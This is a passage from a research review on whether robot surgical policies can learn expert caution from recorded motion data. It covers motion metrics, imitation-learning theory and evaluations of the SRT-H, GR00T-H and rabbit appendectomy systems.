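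Newer robots can also record force. According to *Novel force feedback technology improves suturing in robotic-assisted surgery*, the da Vinci 5's force-sensing instruments measure pushing and pulling at the tip in three directions and let the surgeon feel these forces. They don't convey grip or texture. Force data is now available from real surgery. In *Quantitative analysis of da Vinci 5 force feedback technology*, Nishi, Hirano and Ishiyama (2026) extracted it from the robot's logs for 13 rectal cancer operations by one expert.

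Force readings also depend on what the surgeon can feel. In *Force in robotic thoracic surgery*, which covers 444 chest operations by 73 surgeons, the median force was 1.79 N with feedback off and 1.32 N on the highest setting. The study reviewed past operations instead of assigning settings at random, so gentler surgeons may have preferred more feedback. But average force also fell, by about half, when people received feedback in the experiments that Golahmadi and colleagues reviewed. A low reading may therefore be partly due to better information from the machine.

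Gaze is harder to collect during surgery. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* tracked senior surgeons' gaze on a simulator because staff get in the way in an operating room and eye trackers work only within a certain distance. A surgical robot's console should make tracking easier, since the surgeon looks into a viewer at a fixed distance.

### How a safety check affects a smoothness score

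When caution does appear in a motion log, the usual measures can score it as poor technique. Suppose an expert adds a 10-second check to a 40-second movement, at a point where the hand has already come to rest. The check lengthens the movement to 50 seconds, but because the hand stays still, it adds nothing to the path length L or the total squared jerk J.

With J/T as the average squared jerk, the dimensionless jerk formula that Ueki and colleagues use reduces to:

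DJ = √(J/2) · T² / L

With J and L fixed, the score grows with the square of the duration. The check multiplies the score by (50/40)² = 1.56, so the movement counts as 56% less smooth. Under the usual formula, which *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* also describes, the factor is (50/40)^2.5 = 1.75. If the surgeon has to brake sharply to make the check, the score will be even worse.

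The table shows the effect on other measures if the original movement had an average speed of 10 mm per second, eight peaks in speed and no still periods.

| Measure | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 40 s | 50 s |
| Mean speed | 10 mm/s | 8 mm/s |
| Dwell time | 0% | 20% |
| Speed variation | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Velocity peaks per second | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Dimensionless jerk, relative to the original | 1.00 | 1.56 |

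In the prostate operations that Ueki and colleagues studied, the certified experts were faster and steadier, with less dwell time, more peaks per second and lower jerk. The check shifts all of these measures toward non-expert values.

The penalty depends on the length of the recording. One 10-second check in a 45-minute join would raise dimensionless jerk by only about 0.7%. But enough checks to make the join 25% longer would lower a surgeon's rate from the experts' average of 0.087 peaks per second to 0.070, below the non-experts' average of 0.079.

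Balasubramanian and colleagues treat stops in the middle of a movement as "unwanted" periods of rest, which makes sense for a stroke patient reaching for a cup. For longer activities, they recommend dividing the recording into separate movements and scoring each one. If the recording is divided before and after a surgeon stops to check something, this removes the penalty for stopping, but it gives the surgeon no credit for checking.

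### Hesitation and checking

A surgeon who pauses out of confusion can also look careful in motion data. If two surgeons each hold still for ten seconds before clipping the duct that drains the gallbladder, their motion logs can be identical even though one is checking that it isn't the main bile duct and the other has forgotten where the clip should go.

Researchers often interpret idle time as a sign of inexperience. *Motion analysis for better understanding of psychomotor skills in laparoscopy* suggests that novices need longer to plan their movements and make decisions. But in *Surgical gestures can be used to assess surgical competence in robot-assisted surgery*, Olsen, Svendsen and colleagues (2024) found that novices and experienced surgeons were idle for almost the same share of the time in simulated prostate operations, about 62%. The novices' idle spells were longer, averaging 21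 seconds compared with 15 for the experienced surgeons. Olsen and colleagues think all surgeons need to stop, assess the tissue and plan the next move.

Length alone would not reliably separate the groups, because individual averages varied by several seconds within each group. The difference in length was not statistically significant in one of the three parts of the operation, freeing the neck of the bladder. "Idle" in this study meant only that the person annotating the video had not marked any surgical action, so the hands may have been moving.

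More information about the situation would help explain why a surgeon paused. In the gallbladder example, video could show whether the surgeon had cleared enough fat to see the duct properly, and whether blood was hiding it. Eye tracking could show whether the surgeon was studying the place where the duct meets the gallbladder or looking back and forth between the instruments. A map of the anatomy would show how close the clip was to the main bile duct.

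The next few seconds would also help distinguish a check from confusion. A clip that goes on cleanly at the first attempt suggests a successful check, while several failed attempts or a supervisor taking over suggest confusion. But an expert who discovers a problem during the check may back out and start again, which could look like a mistake.

Even with this information, some pauses would be hard to classify, because experts also stop when they are unsure. In Moulton and Regehr's study, surgeons sometimes stopped to look at scans or ask a colleague for help. A novice who stops because the anatomy looks strange may be right to do so. The pause is valuable if it leads the surgeon to gather information or change the plan.

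### Pauses near known hazards

Pauses are ambiguous, perhaps mainly because the log lacks a map of the anatomy. If experts consistently slow down near a nerve while novices hesitate anywhere, the location of the pauses would be some evidence of judgment. Two studies of simulated ear surgery can partly test this because the simulator's software contains the exact position of every nerve and blood vessel.

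Sewell, Morris and colleagues (2005), in *Quantifying Risky Behavior in Surgical Simulation*, recorded one expert drilling through the bone behind the ear. For each of the 12,573 tiny cubes of bone the expert removed, they logged the drill's force, its speed and its distance from six vulnerable structures. The expert's maximum force and speed were lower close to these structures, rose steeply over a short distance and then leveled off. The researchers used this pattern to set limits for trainees, and the simulator colored bone red where a trainee had exceeded the force limit. They proposed similar feedback for speed.

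The argument predicts this kind of pattern, but the method exaggerates it. At each distance, the limit is the average of the five highest values recorded at that distance or closer, so it can never fall as the drill moves away. An expert who removes 50 cubes near a nerve and 5,000 farther out will also probably reach higher peaks among the 5,000, even without being gentler near the nerve. The study had only one expert and did not test whether the limits separated experts from novices.

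As the paper describes the scoring rule, a trainee's force counts as excessive only if it exceeds the highest of the six limits at that spot. Using the lowest limit would be safer, because a trainee drilling beside the facial nerve could otherwise be judged by the looser limit for a vein much farther away.

In *Do experts practice what they profess?*, Zhou, Wijewickrema and colleagues compared seven experts and six trainees preparing a virtual ear for a hearing implant. They measured agreement within each group by dividing the amount of bone that at least 75% of the surgeons removed by the amount that at least 25% removed. The experts agreed more than the trainees near the facial nerve, in the narrow passage beside it, and around the round window, a membrane that guides the placement of the implant. The groups did not differ significantly elsewhere, including around a large vein and the covering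 of the brain. The p-values below 0.001 come from comparing the groups cube by cube, so they overstate the strength of the evidence from 13 people.

The trainees' results also show why distance from a hazard is a poor measure of caution. Most removed too little bone near the facial nerve, perhaps because they were afraid of hitting it, and then had trouble exposing the round window. The experts uncovered the nerve more thoroughly and could see where they were going. A score that rewarded staying away from the nerve would have favored the trainees.

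Sewell and colleagues looked at force and speed, and Zhou and colleagues looked at which bone the surgeons had removed by the end. Neither study timed pauses. Together, the studies make it plausible that comparing motion data with a map of the hazards would reveal some expert judgment, at least in operations on rigid bone. Soft tissue moves as the surgeon pulls on it, so the map would need constant updating.

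Experts also disagree about which moments call for caution. St-Martin showed the same videos of gallbladder removals to ten surgeons, who had each done more than 250 of these operations, and asked them to think aloud. They agreed closely on some moments of concern, but overall their concerns varied considerably. Watching a video is different from operating, but the result suggests there may be no single correct set of places to pause. St-Martin also points out that surgeons may notice a critical structure and deliberately avoid it without any visible behavior.

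## What can be inferred in theory from watching safe behavior

A robot that learns from recordings can use only the part of a surgeon's caution that shows up in them. It might infer the surgeon's next movement, the cue that prompted that movement, or the goals and limits behind it. Theoretical work on robot learning shows that each of these inferences can be wrong even if every demonstration was safe and the robot predicts the recordings almost perfectly.

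### Copying movements

Suppose a policy has learned suturing from an expert who always holds the needle at a right angle to the gripper's jaws. If the policy picks up a needle at a slight tilt, it is in a situation that no demonstration covered. Its next movement is more likely to be wrong and may tilt the needle more, taking the policy further from its training data. Researchers call this compounding error.

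Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the total penalty from such errors can grow with the square of the task's length. If a task has T steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1, and the policy picks a wrong action with probability ε in the situations an expert encounters, the policy's expected total penalty is at most T²ε higher than the expert's.

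The square arises because a longer task has more steps at which the first error can happen, and more steps left to go wrong after it. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains this with a policy that never recovers from an error. Its first error comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and every step from t onward is wrong. The table shows the result for an error rate of 1%.

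| Steps | Chance of no error | Expected wrong steps if the policy recovers at once | Expected wrong steps if it never recovers | Upper limit, T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 20 | 82% | 0.2 | 2.0 | 4 |
| 40 | 67% | 0.4 | 7.2 | 16 |

If a task becomes twice as long, a policy that recovers immediately from a mistake takes twice as many wrong steps, while a policy that never recovers takes nearly four times as many.

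Long procedures are hard even without this drift. If a robot completes each of an operation's 29 steps 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will complete all 29 only 23% of the time (0.95²⁹). To finish nine operations out of ten, it would need to complete each step 99.6% of the time.

The same arithmetic applies to a small trial in *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026). A robot followed the thread while a surgeon sewed artificial tissue in rounds of five stitches. It succeeded on 23 of 25 stitches (92%) but completed three of the five rounds. Independent failures at that rate would spoil about a third of rounds, so drift isn't needed to explain the result. Both failures came on the fifth stitch, which might mean that small disturbances had built up, but two failures are too few to tell.

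### Correcting the learner's own mistakes

If the trouble is that experts never visit the situations a policy gets itself into, one remedy is to ask the expert about those situations. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced a method for this called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
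2. Run the policy and record every situation it reaches.
3. Have the expert give the right action for each of those situations.
4. Add these examples to the training data, retrain, and repeat.

In early rounds the expert can control the robot part of the time, because the first policies make mistakes that later ones won't.

With enough rounds, the limit on the extra cost falls from T²ε to roughly uTε, where T is the number of steps in the task and ε now measures errors in the situations the policy itself reaches. Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right afterwards. If the needle is tilted, for example, the expert can grip it again and lose only a few steps. For a 100-step task, if u is 5 and ε is 0.001 in both formulas, the limit falls from 10 to 0.5.

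If the policy cuts through a bile duct, however, the expert can't undo the damage within the task, so u can be as large as the number of steps remaining, and the limit again grows with the square of T. According to *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, no method can avoid this in general, even if the learner can consult the expert as it goes. DAgger therefore helps most with mistakes that a surgeon can repair. The theory also caps the cost of each step at 1, so it measures time spent off course and understates the harm of a single catastrophic movement.

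Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game and Super Mario Bros., where a crash harms nobody. Training a surgical policy this way would mean letting it make mistakes while it is only partly trained, which restricts the method to simulators, bench-top models and perhaps animal tissue.

### When movements are continuous

The T²ε limit is based on counting each action as right or wrong. This suits a choice between two instruments better than the path of a needle, which never exactly matches the expert's. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that errors in continuous movement can grow exponentially with the length of the task. This can happen if the policy responds smoothly and predictably to what it observes, even in a stable system, where the effects of a small disturbance die out by themselves.

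The proof uses two systems that can't be distinguished from the demonstrations alone. In each one, the expert makes small corrections that keep the movement steady, but the same corrections would make the other system unstable. A learner that imitates the expert closely must therefore risk destabilizing one of them. In a simulation designed to be hard in this way, random control signals eventually produced smaller errors than any of the learned policies.

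If the system may be unstable, no learning method can rule out exponential growth in errors from expert recordings alone. But Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that simple copying works well when the expert keeps the system steady and the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the ideal path. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies a related remedy, exploring while collecting demonstrations. It also studies having the policy commit to several movements at a time.

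These are worst-case results, and nobody has shown that suturing is as hard as the systems in the proofs. They still give a reason not to train only on the smoothest trials, because ten nearly identical expert passes contain little information about how to bring a needle back when it is two millimeters off.

### Missing causes

A policy can also learn the right movement from the wrong cue. Suppose a scan before an operation shows an artery unusually close on the left, so the surgeon dissects on the right. The surgeon's hospital also uses an extra retractor for such patients, to hold tissue out of the way. If the policy is trained on video and motion data, its training data includes the retractor but not the scan, so it may learn to dissect on the right whenever the extra retractor is present. At a hospital that uses the extra retractor in every operation, that policy would dissect on the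 right even when the artery was on that side.

If nothing in the recording indicates what the scan showed, the result may be worse. Suppose a surgeon passes 4 mm to the left of a vessel in half of patients and 4 mm to the right in the other half. A policy trained to minimize average squared error will steer toward the middle, where the vessel is. The same problem arises if the surgeon eases off because the tissue feels tight but the robot's log has no force readings.

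de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, studied policies that mistake a correlated cue for the cause of an expert's action. In their main example, a driving policy sees both the road and a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. It can predict braking well from the light alone, but when it drives, the light stays off until it brakes, so it may not brake for a pedestrian. A policy that can't see the dashboard has to learn from the road and drives better.

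The same problem occurs with less obvious cues. de Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in a realistic driving simulator that compared two policies, only one of which received the car's recent path. That policy predicted held-out demonstrations better, but it drove little more than half as far as the other and had almost twice as many collisions. Low error on held-out recordings is therefore weak evidence that a policy is safe to run.

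A policy trained on surgical motion data can learn to continue the instrument's current motion, because the data includes the instrument's speed. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes this "inertia problem" in driving, where a policy learns that a stopped car stays stopped. If a surgeon holds still for ten seconds to check the anatomy before clipping a duct, a log with 30 readings a second will contain about 300 still readings, and all but the last will be followed by another still reading. A policy that always stays still once it has stopped would be right more than 99% of the time during the pause, but it might never place the clip.

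### Finding the right cue

More recordings of the same kind may not help, because the misleading cue is just as reliable in the new ones. De Haan and colleagues instead trained one network that could act on any subset of its inputs. With 20 possible cues, there are about a million subsets. They then chose among the subsets either by running the resulting policies to see which did best, or by asking an expert about situations where the policies disagreed. Asking about those situations took far fewer questions than DAgger.

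Another approach starts from a diagram of what affects what. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) simulated a maze robot that couldn't sense its own orientation and had only a compass that the wind disturbed. Ordinary imitation methods relied on the compass and almost always failed when the wind changed. The diagram showed that the robot should ignore the compass, and the paper's two new methods reached about 90% of the expert's success rate on average.

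Those methods learned partly by trial and error, which is much easier in a simulated maze than on a patient. Even with the right cues, simple copying suffered from compounding error, and its success rate fell from 89% of the expert's in a medium maze to 71% in a large one. Someone would also have to draw the diagram for an operation, and a missing arrow could lead the policy to rely on the wrong cue.

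*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) separates hidden causes that the expert can observe from disturbances that the expert can't. If the expert can observe the cause, the recording so far may reveal it. For example, a surgeon who has stayed to the right for five minutes has probably seen something on the left. But a policy that uses this history also has more opportunity to copy its own last movement, as the driving policy did.

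Gaze data could help when the cause of a surgeon's action is visible. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where people look to discourage a policy from relying on irrelevant parts of an image. A surgeon's gaze might direct a policy to the duct and away from the retractor, but it can't supply a scan or a feeling of resistance missing from the recording. As of November 2026, *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* still called the problem "a standing hazard" and noted that nobody had shown that a fix for one form works on another.

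### Inferring what the surgeon wants

A robot could try to learn the purpose of an expert's movements, rather than copy them, and work out its own movements from that. Inverse reinforcement learning does this by searching for a reward function, a rule that scores behavior, under which the expert's behavior gets the highest possible score. A robot with the right reward function could, in principle, respond sensibly to situations that no demonstration covered.

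Many rewards explain the same behavior, a problem that *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* calls "degeneracy". *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) points out the most extreme case, in which a reward of zero for everything makes all behavior equally good and so fits any demonstration.

More plausible rewards are also hard to tell apart. Suppose a surgeon moves a needle 55 mm around a blood vessel, staying 6 mm away from it, when a 40 mm path would have passed 1 mm away. If the reward is minus the path length plus *w* times the clearance, the surgeon has accepted 15 mm of extra path for 5 mm of extra clearance. Any *w* above 3 explains that choice.

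A robot with *w* = 4 and one with *w* = 400 would both repeat the demonstration. But if the same clearance required a 25 mm detour in the next patient, the first robot would take the short path beside the vessel, while the second would take the detour, and would do so even if it were almost two meters long. One demonstration can't show which weight matches the surgeon's priorities, and neither weight rules out touching the vessel.

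### Inferring what is forbidden

Constraint inference looks for such absolute limits. In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) infer these limits from the paths an expert didn't take. If the expert chose the safe path that scores best on some measure, any better-scoring path that the robot could physically follow must be unsafe. When the measure is length, the 55 mm detour implies that the 40 mm path enters a forbidden region.

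One demonstration doesn't show where the forbidden region is. If the short path is divided into ten cells of 4 mm, and the surgeon's path passed through the first two and the last two, at least one of the other six must be forbidden, which leaves 63 possible combinations. Further demonstrations can narrow them down. In a five-by-five grid with more than 33 million possible forbidden regions, Chou and colleagues used four demonstrations to reduce the number to three. They couldn't reduce it further because no shorter path went through only one of the two cells still in doubt.

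Some safe behavior reveals no limit. If the surgeon can reach the target in a straight line, no shorter path exists, so a method based on path length cannot detect a limit around a vessel just beside that line. An expert may show excellent judgment by positioning the tissue so that the direct path is safe, but the recorded motion then contains no detour to analyze.

The inference also depends on the surgeon being close to optimal. If an expert's path may be up to a fraction δ longer than the shortest safe one, only paths shorter than 55/(1 + δ) mm are certainly forbidden. With δ = 0.10, the cutoff is 50 mm, so we can still infer that the 40 mm path is forbidden. At δ = 0.375, the cutoff falls to 40 mm and we no longer can.

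Even an efficient surgeon may be minimizing something other than length. The table gives four explanations for the detour and what each one predicts.

| Reason for the detour | What the surgeon would do if conditions changed |
|---|---|
| The vessel | Take the short path when the vessel is somewhere else |
| Visibility | Take it once the camera has a clear view of the needle |
| Habit | Keep taking the detour even with no vessel there |
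| Instrument reach | Take it when the instrument enters the body at a different point |

The method can rule out the last explanation if it is given the robot's joint limits. It can't rule out visibility or habit unless the cost function already includes them. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations, so these methods generally assume the reward is known.

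One way to justify that assumption is to measure the cost function separately. Scobee and Sastry learned how people normally walk from other researchers' recordings of people crossing an empty space, then analyzed recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle. Their program correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle, but also marked three squares of open floor as forbidden. They had to limit how many constraints it could add, because forbidding everything that nobody demonstrated would otherwise fit the data best.

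Their method also requires that no demonstration breaks the rule. If one of 100 surgeons brushes against the vessel and the recording stays in the dataset, the program can no longer infer that touching it is forbidden. Real operations contain many small errors, so researchers would have to find and remove the relevant ones first.

Newer methods relax some of these requirements. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) presents a method that works without advance knowledge of how the system responds to each action, which would be useful for soft tissue. The method learns these responses from the demonstrations and uses them to simulate better-scoring paths that the expert avoided. But the paper tests it only in simulation, and the main version still assumes a known reward and an expert who is at least locally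 optimal and never breaks the rule.

### Data that would help

Demonstrations of recovery are the most direct remedy for compounding error. A surgeon can deliberately start with a tilted needle or a slack thread and show how to correct it, and some surgical policies already train on such recordings. Operations with trainees may contain similar examples. When a supervisor takes over, the log records a situation that a less skilled person got into and what an expert did next, much as in DAgger. But supervisors choose when to step in, so we would learn little from the log about mistakes they let pass.

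Near misses would help to locate the limits of safe behavior. Constraint inference has to assume that a shorter path was unsafe because the surgeon didn't take it, but a path that raters have marked as a near miss is evidence of danger whatever the surgeon was trying to minimize. Raters often disagree about near misses, so these labels might suit a version of Chou and colleagues' method that accepts paths labeled with a probability of being unsafe.

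A surgeon's stated reason can help distinguish between explanations that fit the motion data equally well. A comment such as "I'm staying off the vein" rules out many explanations that another hundred recordings without commentary might not. However, surgeons may not notice their own habits, and may give a tidier reason afterwards than they had at the time.

The strongest evidence would come from changing one thing and seeing whether the surgeon's behavior changes too. Rickenbach, Lee and colleagues (2025) did something similar in *DEMONSTRATE* with a robot arm working at a table. They collected one set of demonstrations in which an unsafe region affected the best path and another in which it didn't. In a surgical laboratory, researchers could have the same surgeon pass a needle through a model with a vessel in place, then without it, then with the camera moved.

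They could also choose the needle's start and end points to make each demonstration as informative as possible. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) takes this approach with simulated vehicles and a real robot arm. If the surgeon took the 40 mm path as soon as the vessel was gone, and returned to the detour when it was put back, habit and instrument reach would be poor explanations for the detour.

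## Robot policies trained on recorded surgical motion

Robots running policies trained on demonstrations have clipped and cut the tubes of pig gallbladders, sewn stitches in silicone and removed the appendixes of live rabbits. These results show that a robot can learn much of the mechanics of surgery from recordings. They provide less evidence about whether it can learn an expert's caution, because some of the demonstrators were laboratory staff and the researchers measured completed tasks in much more detail than harm to tissue.

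### Clipping and cutting a gallbladder

To remove a gallbladder, a surgeon has to close and cut the cystic duct, which carries bile, and the cystic artery, which supplies blood. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a da Vinci Research Kit to do this on pig organs outside the body. The robot grasps the neck of the gallbladder, places three clips on each tube and cuts between them. The procedure has 17 steps, including the return movements.

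SRT-H has two neural networks, a planner and a motion policy. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a report on the work, the planner processes the five latest camera frames every three seconds. It outputs the next step and whether the robot needs correcting. If correction is needed, it also outputs a short instruction, such as "move the left gripper closer to me". The motion policy takes either the step or the correction, along with camera images, and produces about two seconds of movement.

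The robot completed all 17 steps on each of eight gallbladders it hadn't trained on. People loaded the clips and changed the instruments, but nobody took control of its movements. Eight successes in a row are compatible with a true success rate as low as 63% (the lower end of the 95% confidence interval). Showing that the robot fails less than 1% of the time would take about 300 successes in a row.

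The project page for *SRT-H* (2025) lists tests of four reduced versions of the system. One had no corrective instructions, one no wrist cameras, and one no planner. The fourth skipped a round of training with a version of DAgger, in which the planner learns from corrections to its instructions while it runs. The researchers compared the versions on success, duration and recovery from bad positions, and concluded that the two-level design helped the robot recover. Axel Krieger, one of the researchers, said in an interview for Medical Design Briefs' *Autonomous Surgery* that by the time of testing the system performed the steps correctly on its own.

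The planner selected the right next step 97% of the time and correctly identified whether a correction was needed 95% of the time. It selected the right correction, out of 18 possible movements, 70% of the time. A wrong correction in open space matters little because the planner chooses again three seconds later, but it would matter more if the scissors were already closing.

One video on the project page shows the clip applier reaching around both tubes at once before the planner corrects it. A hospital error review would probably call this a near miss. The researchers counted the corrections on each gallbladder, which is the closest any study in this section came to counting near misses, but the count also includes harmless events such as failed grasps.

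In a preliminary comparison with an expert surgeon, the robot moved less and more smoothly but took nearly 41% longer. The test used instruments altered to make the motions of clipping and cutting without doing either, so the surgeon and the robot could work on the same tissue.

The robot therefore beat an expert on path length and smoothness, two common measures of surgical skill, in a test where neither could injure anything by clipping or cutting it. A policy trained on thousands of similar recordings may produce smooth motion simply because it averages out individual variations.

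### Demonstrations by two research assistants

*ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the paper that released the robot's training data, reports that two research assistants without clinical roles recorded the demonstrations after a surgical resident trained them. One of the two recorded about 94% of the 18,343 demonstrations, so the robot mostly imitates one person who is not a surgeon. The Independent, however, reported that the robot had learned by watching Johns Hopkins surgeons.

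Much of the surgical judgment also came before the recordings began. The team had already cleared the tissue around the duct and artery until both were clearly visible, which surgeons call the critical view of safety. They excluded about 10% of the organs for unusual anatomy, such as an artery that branched or crossed the duct. A surgeon who finds such an artery in a patient has to recognize it and change the plan.

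The data contains few real clips or cuts. To repeat each step many times on one organ, the assistants used clips that didn't latch and stopped before the scissors had fully closed. Only the last repetition used a working clip or a real cut. For the other cutting demonstrations, the researchers edited the motion data so that the scissors appeared to close at a steady rate. In most of the cutting data, then, the final closing of the scissors, the one movement that can't be undone, was calculated, not recorded, and the video shows no tissue being cut.

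### Rehearsed mistakes

About 28% of the demonstrations (5,155) are recoveries. The assistant deliberately put the robot in a bad position, for example with its grippers misaligned, and then showed how to complete the step. During training, a correction flag marks these examples, so the motion policy learns to behave differently when the planner turns the flag on.

This applies the main remedy for compounding error. In Hansen and colleagues' plots, ordinary demonstrations follow similar paths while the recoveries spread out, as the theory of imitation with continuous movements recommends.

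The rehearsed mistakes all start with a misplaced instrument and intact tissue, and the corrections are small movements in directions such as up, down or toward the operator. A policy can learn from these examples how to retry a grasp, but not how to respond to a torn duct or a bleeding artery.

### Open-H and GR00T-H

*SutureBot* (2025), a benchmark for robot suturing, describes SRT-H's tasks as "notably less-dexterous" than suturing and calls the complete suturing process an unsolved problem. In the benchmark, a robot has to pick up a needle, pass it between its instruments, push it through a silicone pad, pull it out and tie a knot. The training data totals about six hours and includes recovery demonstrations.

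*Open-H-Embodiment* (Nelson, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined recordings from more than 50 institutions to find out whether more surgical data would help. The resulting dataset, Open-H, has 780 hours of video and motion from 20 kinds of robot, compared with three hours in JIGSAWS. Operations on patients account for 499 hours, almost all from CMR Surgical's Versius robot. The rest comes from bench-top models, animal tissue and simulators. A file with each dataset in the collection states the operator's skill, from expert surgeon to machine-learning researcher.

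The researchers used 601 hours of this data to train GR00T-H, a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movement. They started from GR00T-N1.6, NVIDIA's general-purpose robot model, and later tuned GR00T-H on each test task. The Versius operations make up about four-fifths of the 601 hours, but the researchers limited them to 20% of the training steps so that one robot wouldn't dominate. Most of the surgical training used other recordings, largely made in laboratories.

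The table shows how many of 20 attempts at the suturing benchmark were still succeeding after each stage. ACT is a smaller policy that learned only from the benchmark's data. LingBot-VA, which predicts future video as well as movement, had trained on 50 hours of Open-H.

| Policy | Needle passed between instruments | Needle pushed through | Whole suture |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T-H | 20 | 12 | 5 |
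| GR00T-N1.6 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| LingBot-VA | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| ACT | | 4 | 0 |

GR00T-H was the only policy to finish, but five completions in 20 attempts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 9% to 49%. Its lead over any one of the three other policies is borderline by Fisher's exact test (p ≈ 0.047), before correcting for multiple comparisons. GR00T-H also led at pushing the needle through, which makes a real advantage more likely. The robot's instruments had worn during the months of testing, and ACT did worse than in its original evaluation, so some of GR00T-H's advantage may come from coping better with worn equipment.

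Nelson and colleagues then tested GR00T-H on pork belly, dividing one suture into 29 steps and trying each step ten times. The average success rate was 64%. The robot succeeded in all ten attempts at picking up the needle and at each of three knot-tying steps. It succeeded four times out of ten at opening the wound, twice at one of the thread-cutting steps, and three times at the other.

The researchers set up each step separately, so 64% is the average success rate for a single step, not for a whole suture. If each attempt is independent and the robot can't try again, its chance of completing all ten of the weakest steps they list is about one in 4,500.

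Many of the failures came in steps that involve touching tissue or closely coordinating the instruments. Nelson and colleagues suggest cutting is hard because the motion is quick and precise. They think more data on the weak steps could fix the problem, but they also want labels for tissue contact, the state of the instruments and types of failure. Open-H consists mostly of successful demonstrations. Of its 119 datasets, five include the operator's gaze and one, on ultrasound scanning, includes force.

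Nelson and colleagues write that GR00T-H "has no way to detect or respond to" events such as tissue tearing, an instrument breaking or a patient moving. They add that nobody yet knows how it would perform on living tissue, which bleeds and moves.

The missing-cause problem also affects the hospital recordings, and 489 hours of Versius operations don't remove it. Nelson and colleagues point out that the surgeon's next movement often depends on the patient's history, earlier events and personal preference, none of which a single camera image contains.

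### Surgeons' own instruments and live rabbits

Most keyhole surgery doesn't involve a robot, so nothing records how the instruments move. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) clipped small sensors to ordinary hand-held instruments. The sensors measure how the shaft tilts and rolls, how far it extends into the body and how wide the jaws are open. Surgeons could then produce training data while operating as usual, without wearing trackers.

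The researchers trained a policy on 849 demonstrations of appendix removal, totaling 135 minutes, from four live rabbits. The policy then controlled two general-purpose robot arms in operations on four other live rabbits. The surgeon positioned the instruments and handed over control. The surgeon also had to press a key to indicate the current phase to the policy, because the program for recognizing phases agreed with the surgeon only 24.6% of the time.

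In three rabbits, the policy grasped and lifted the appendix, brought in the second instrument, and cut through the appendix with electrical energy, taking 15 to 34 seconds. In the fourth, a limit on the arm's joints stopped the robot before the policy could move it, and the team finished by hand.

Yee and colleagues measured safety in more ways than the other studies:

| Measure | Result | Limitation |
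|---|---|---|
| Sideways movement where the instrument enters the body | At most 0.84 mm, against a 5 mm limit for stopping the robot | Can miss damage at the instrument's tip |
| Jaws closed while the current was on | In all 108 readings | The system blocked the current unless the jaws were closed |
| Survival for seven days | All four rabbits, with no visible abnormality | The policy had operated on only three |

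The second result is therefore more a test of the block than of the policy. Three survivors out of three is also consistent with a true survival rate as low as 29%. The study didn't measure the force on the tissue directly.

Real cuts were as scarce here as in the gallbladder data. The surgeon rehearsed each rabbit's cut several times with the current off, then divided the appendix once. The recordings contain only four cuts made with the current on, one per animal.

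Yee and colleagues didn't give the policy the current jaw opening, because the policy would then learn to keep closing jaws that were already closed (the inertia problem).

They also tested whether training on dead tissue carries over to living animals. Starting from a policy trained on rabbit cadavers lowered the prediction error when they used a quarter of the live-animal data, but made little difference when they used half or all of it. Policies with and without the cadaver training passed the same checks before surgery. The researchers conclude that a policy for living tissue needs demonstrations on living tissue. However, they compared the two kinds of policy only on recordings, and their own simulator tests show that such comparisons can be misleading.

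### Closer imitation and less safe behavior

Before the live operations, Yee and colleagues compared 31 policy designs in a simulator. One design choice was how many blocks of a pretrained image network, from zero to four, to update using the surgical data.

The table shows the average error in predicting the surgeon's actions on held-out recordings, followed by the results of 16 simulated attempts. A violation means the instrument strained the entry port by more than 10 mm, usually because the policy pushed too hard or drove the instrument into something. A full approach means lifting the appendix, reaching the cutting site and closing the jaws on tissue without a violation.

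| Blocks that training could change | Prediction error | Violations | Full approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.152 | 6% | 44% |
| 1 | 0.148 | 19% | 81% |
| 2 | 0.146 | 19% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.143 | 56% | 38% |
| 4 | 0.142 | 69% | 31% |

The policies became more dangerous as they got better at predicting the surgeon, probably because held-out recordings don't test what a policy does once it is off course. The individual percentages are rough, with 16 attempts per design, but the difference in violations between zero and four blocks is very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0006).

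Timing errors had a similar effect. One sensor's readings lagged behind the others by about a third of a second. When the researchers left the lag in the training data, the prediction error fell to 0.138, the lowest of all the versions discussed here, but the success rate for lifts dropped from 81% to 19%. The held-out recordings had the same lag, so the prediction error couldn't reveal it.

A policy that does nothing never strains the port, so a low violation rate isn't enough on its own. Yee and colleagues also trained GR00T-H on their data. The model had violations in only 12% of attempts, but it never made a full approach. They chose the design with one adjustable block because it made the most full approaches with few violations.

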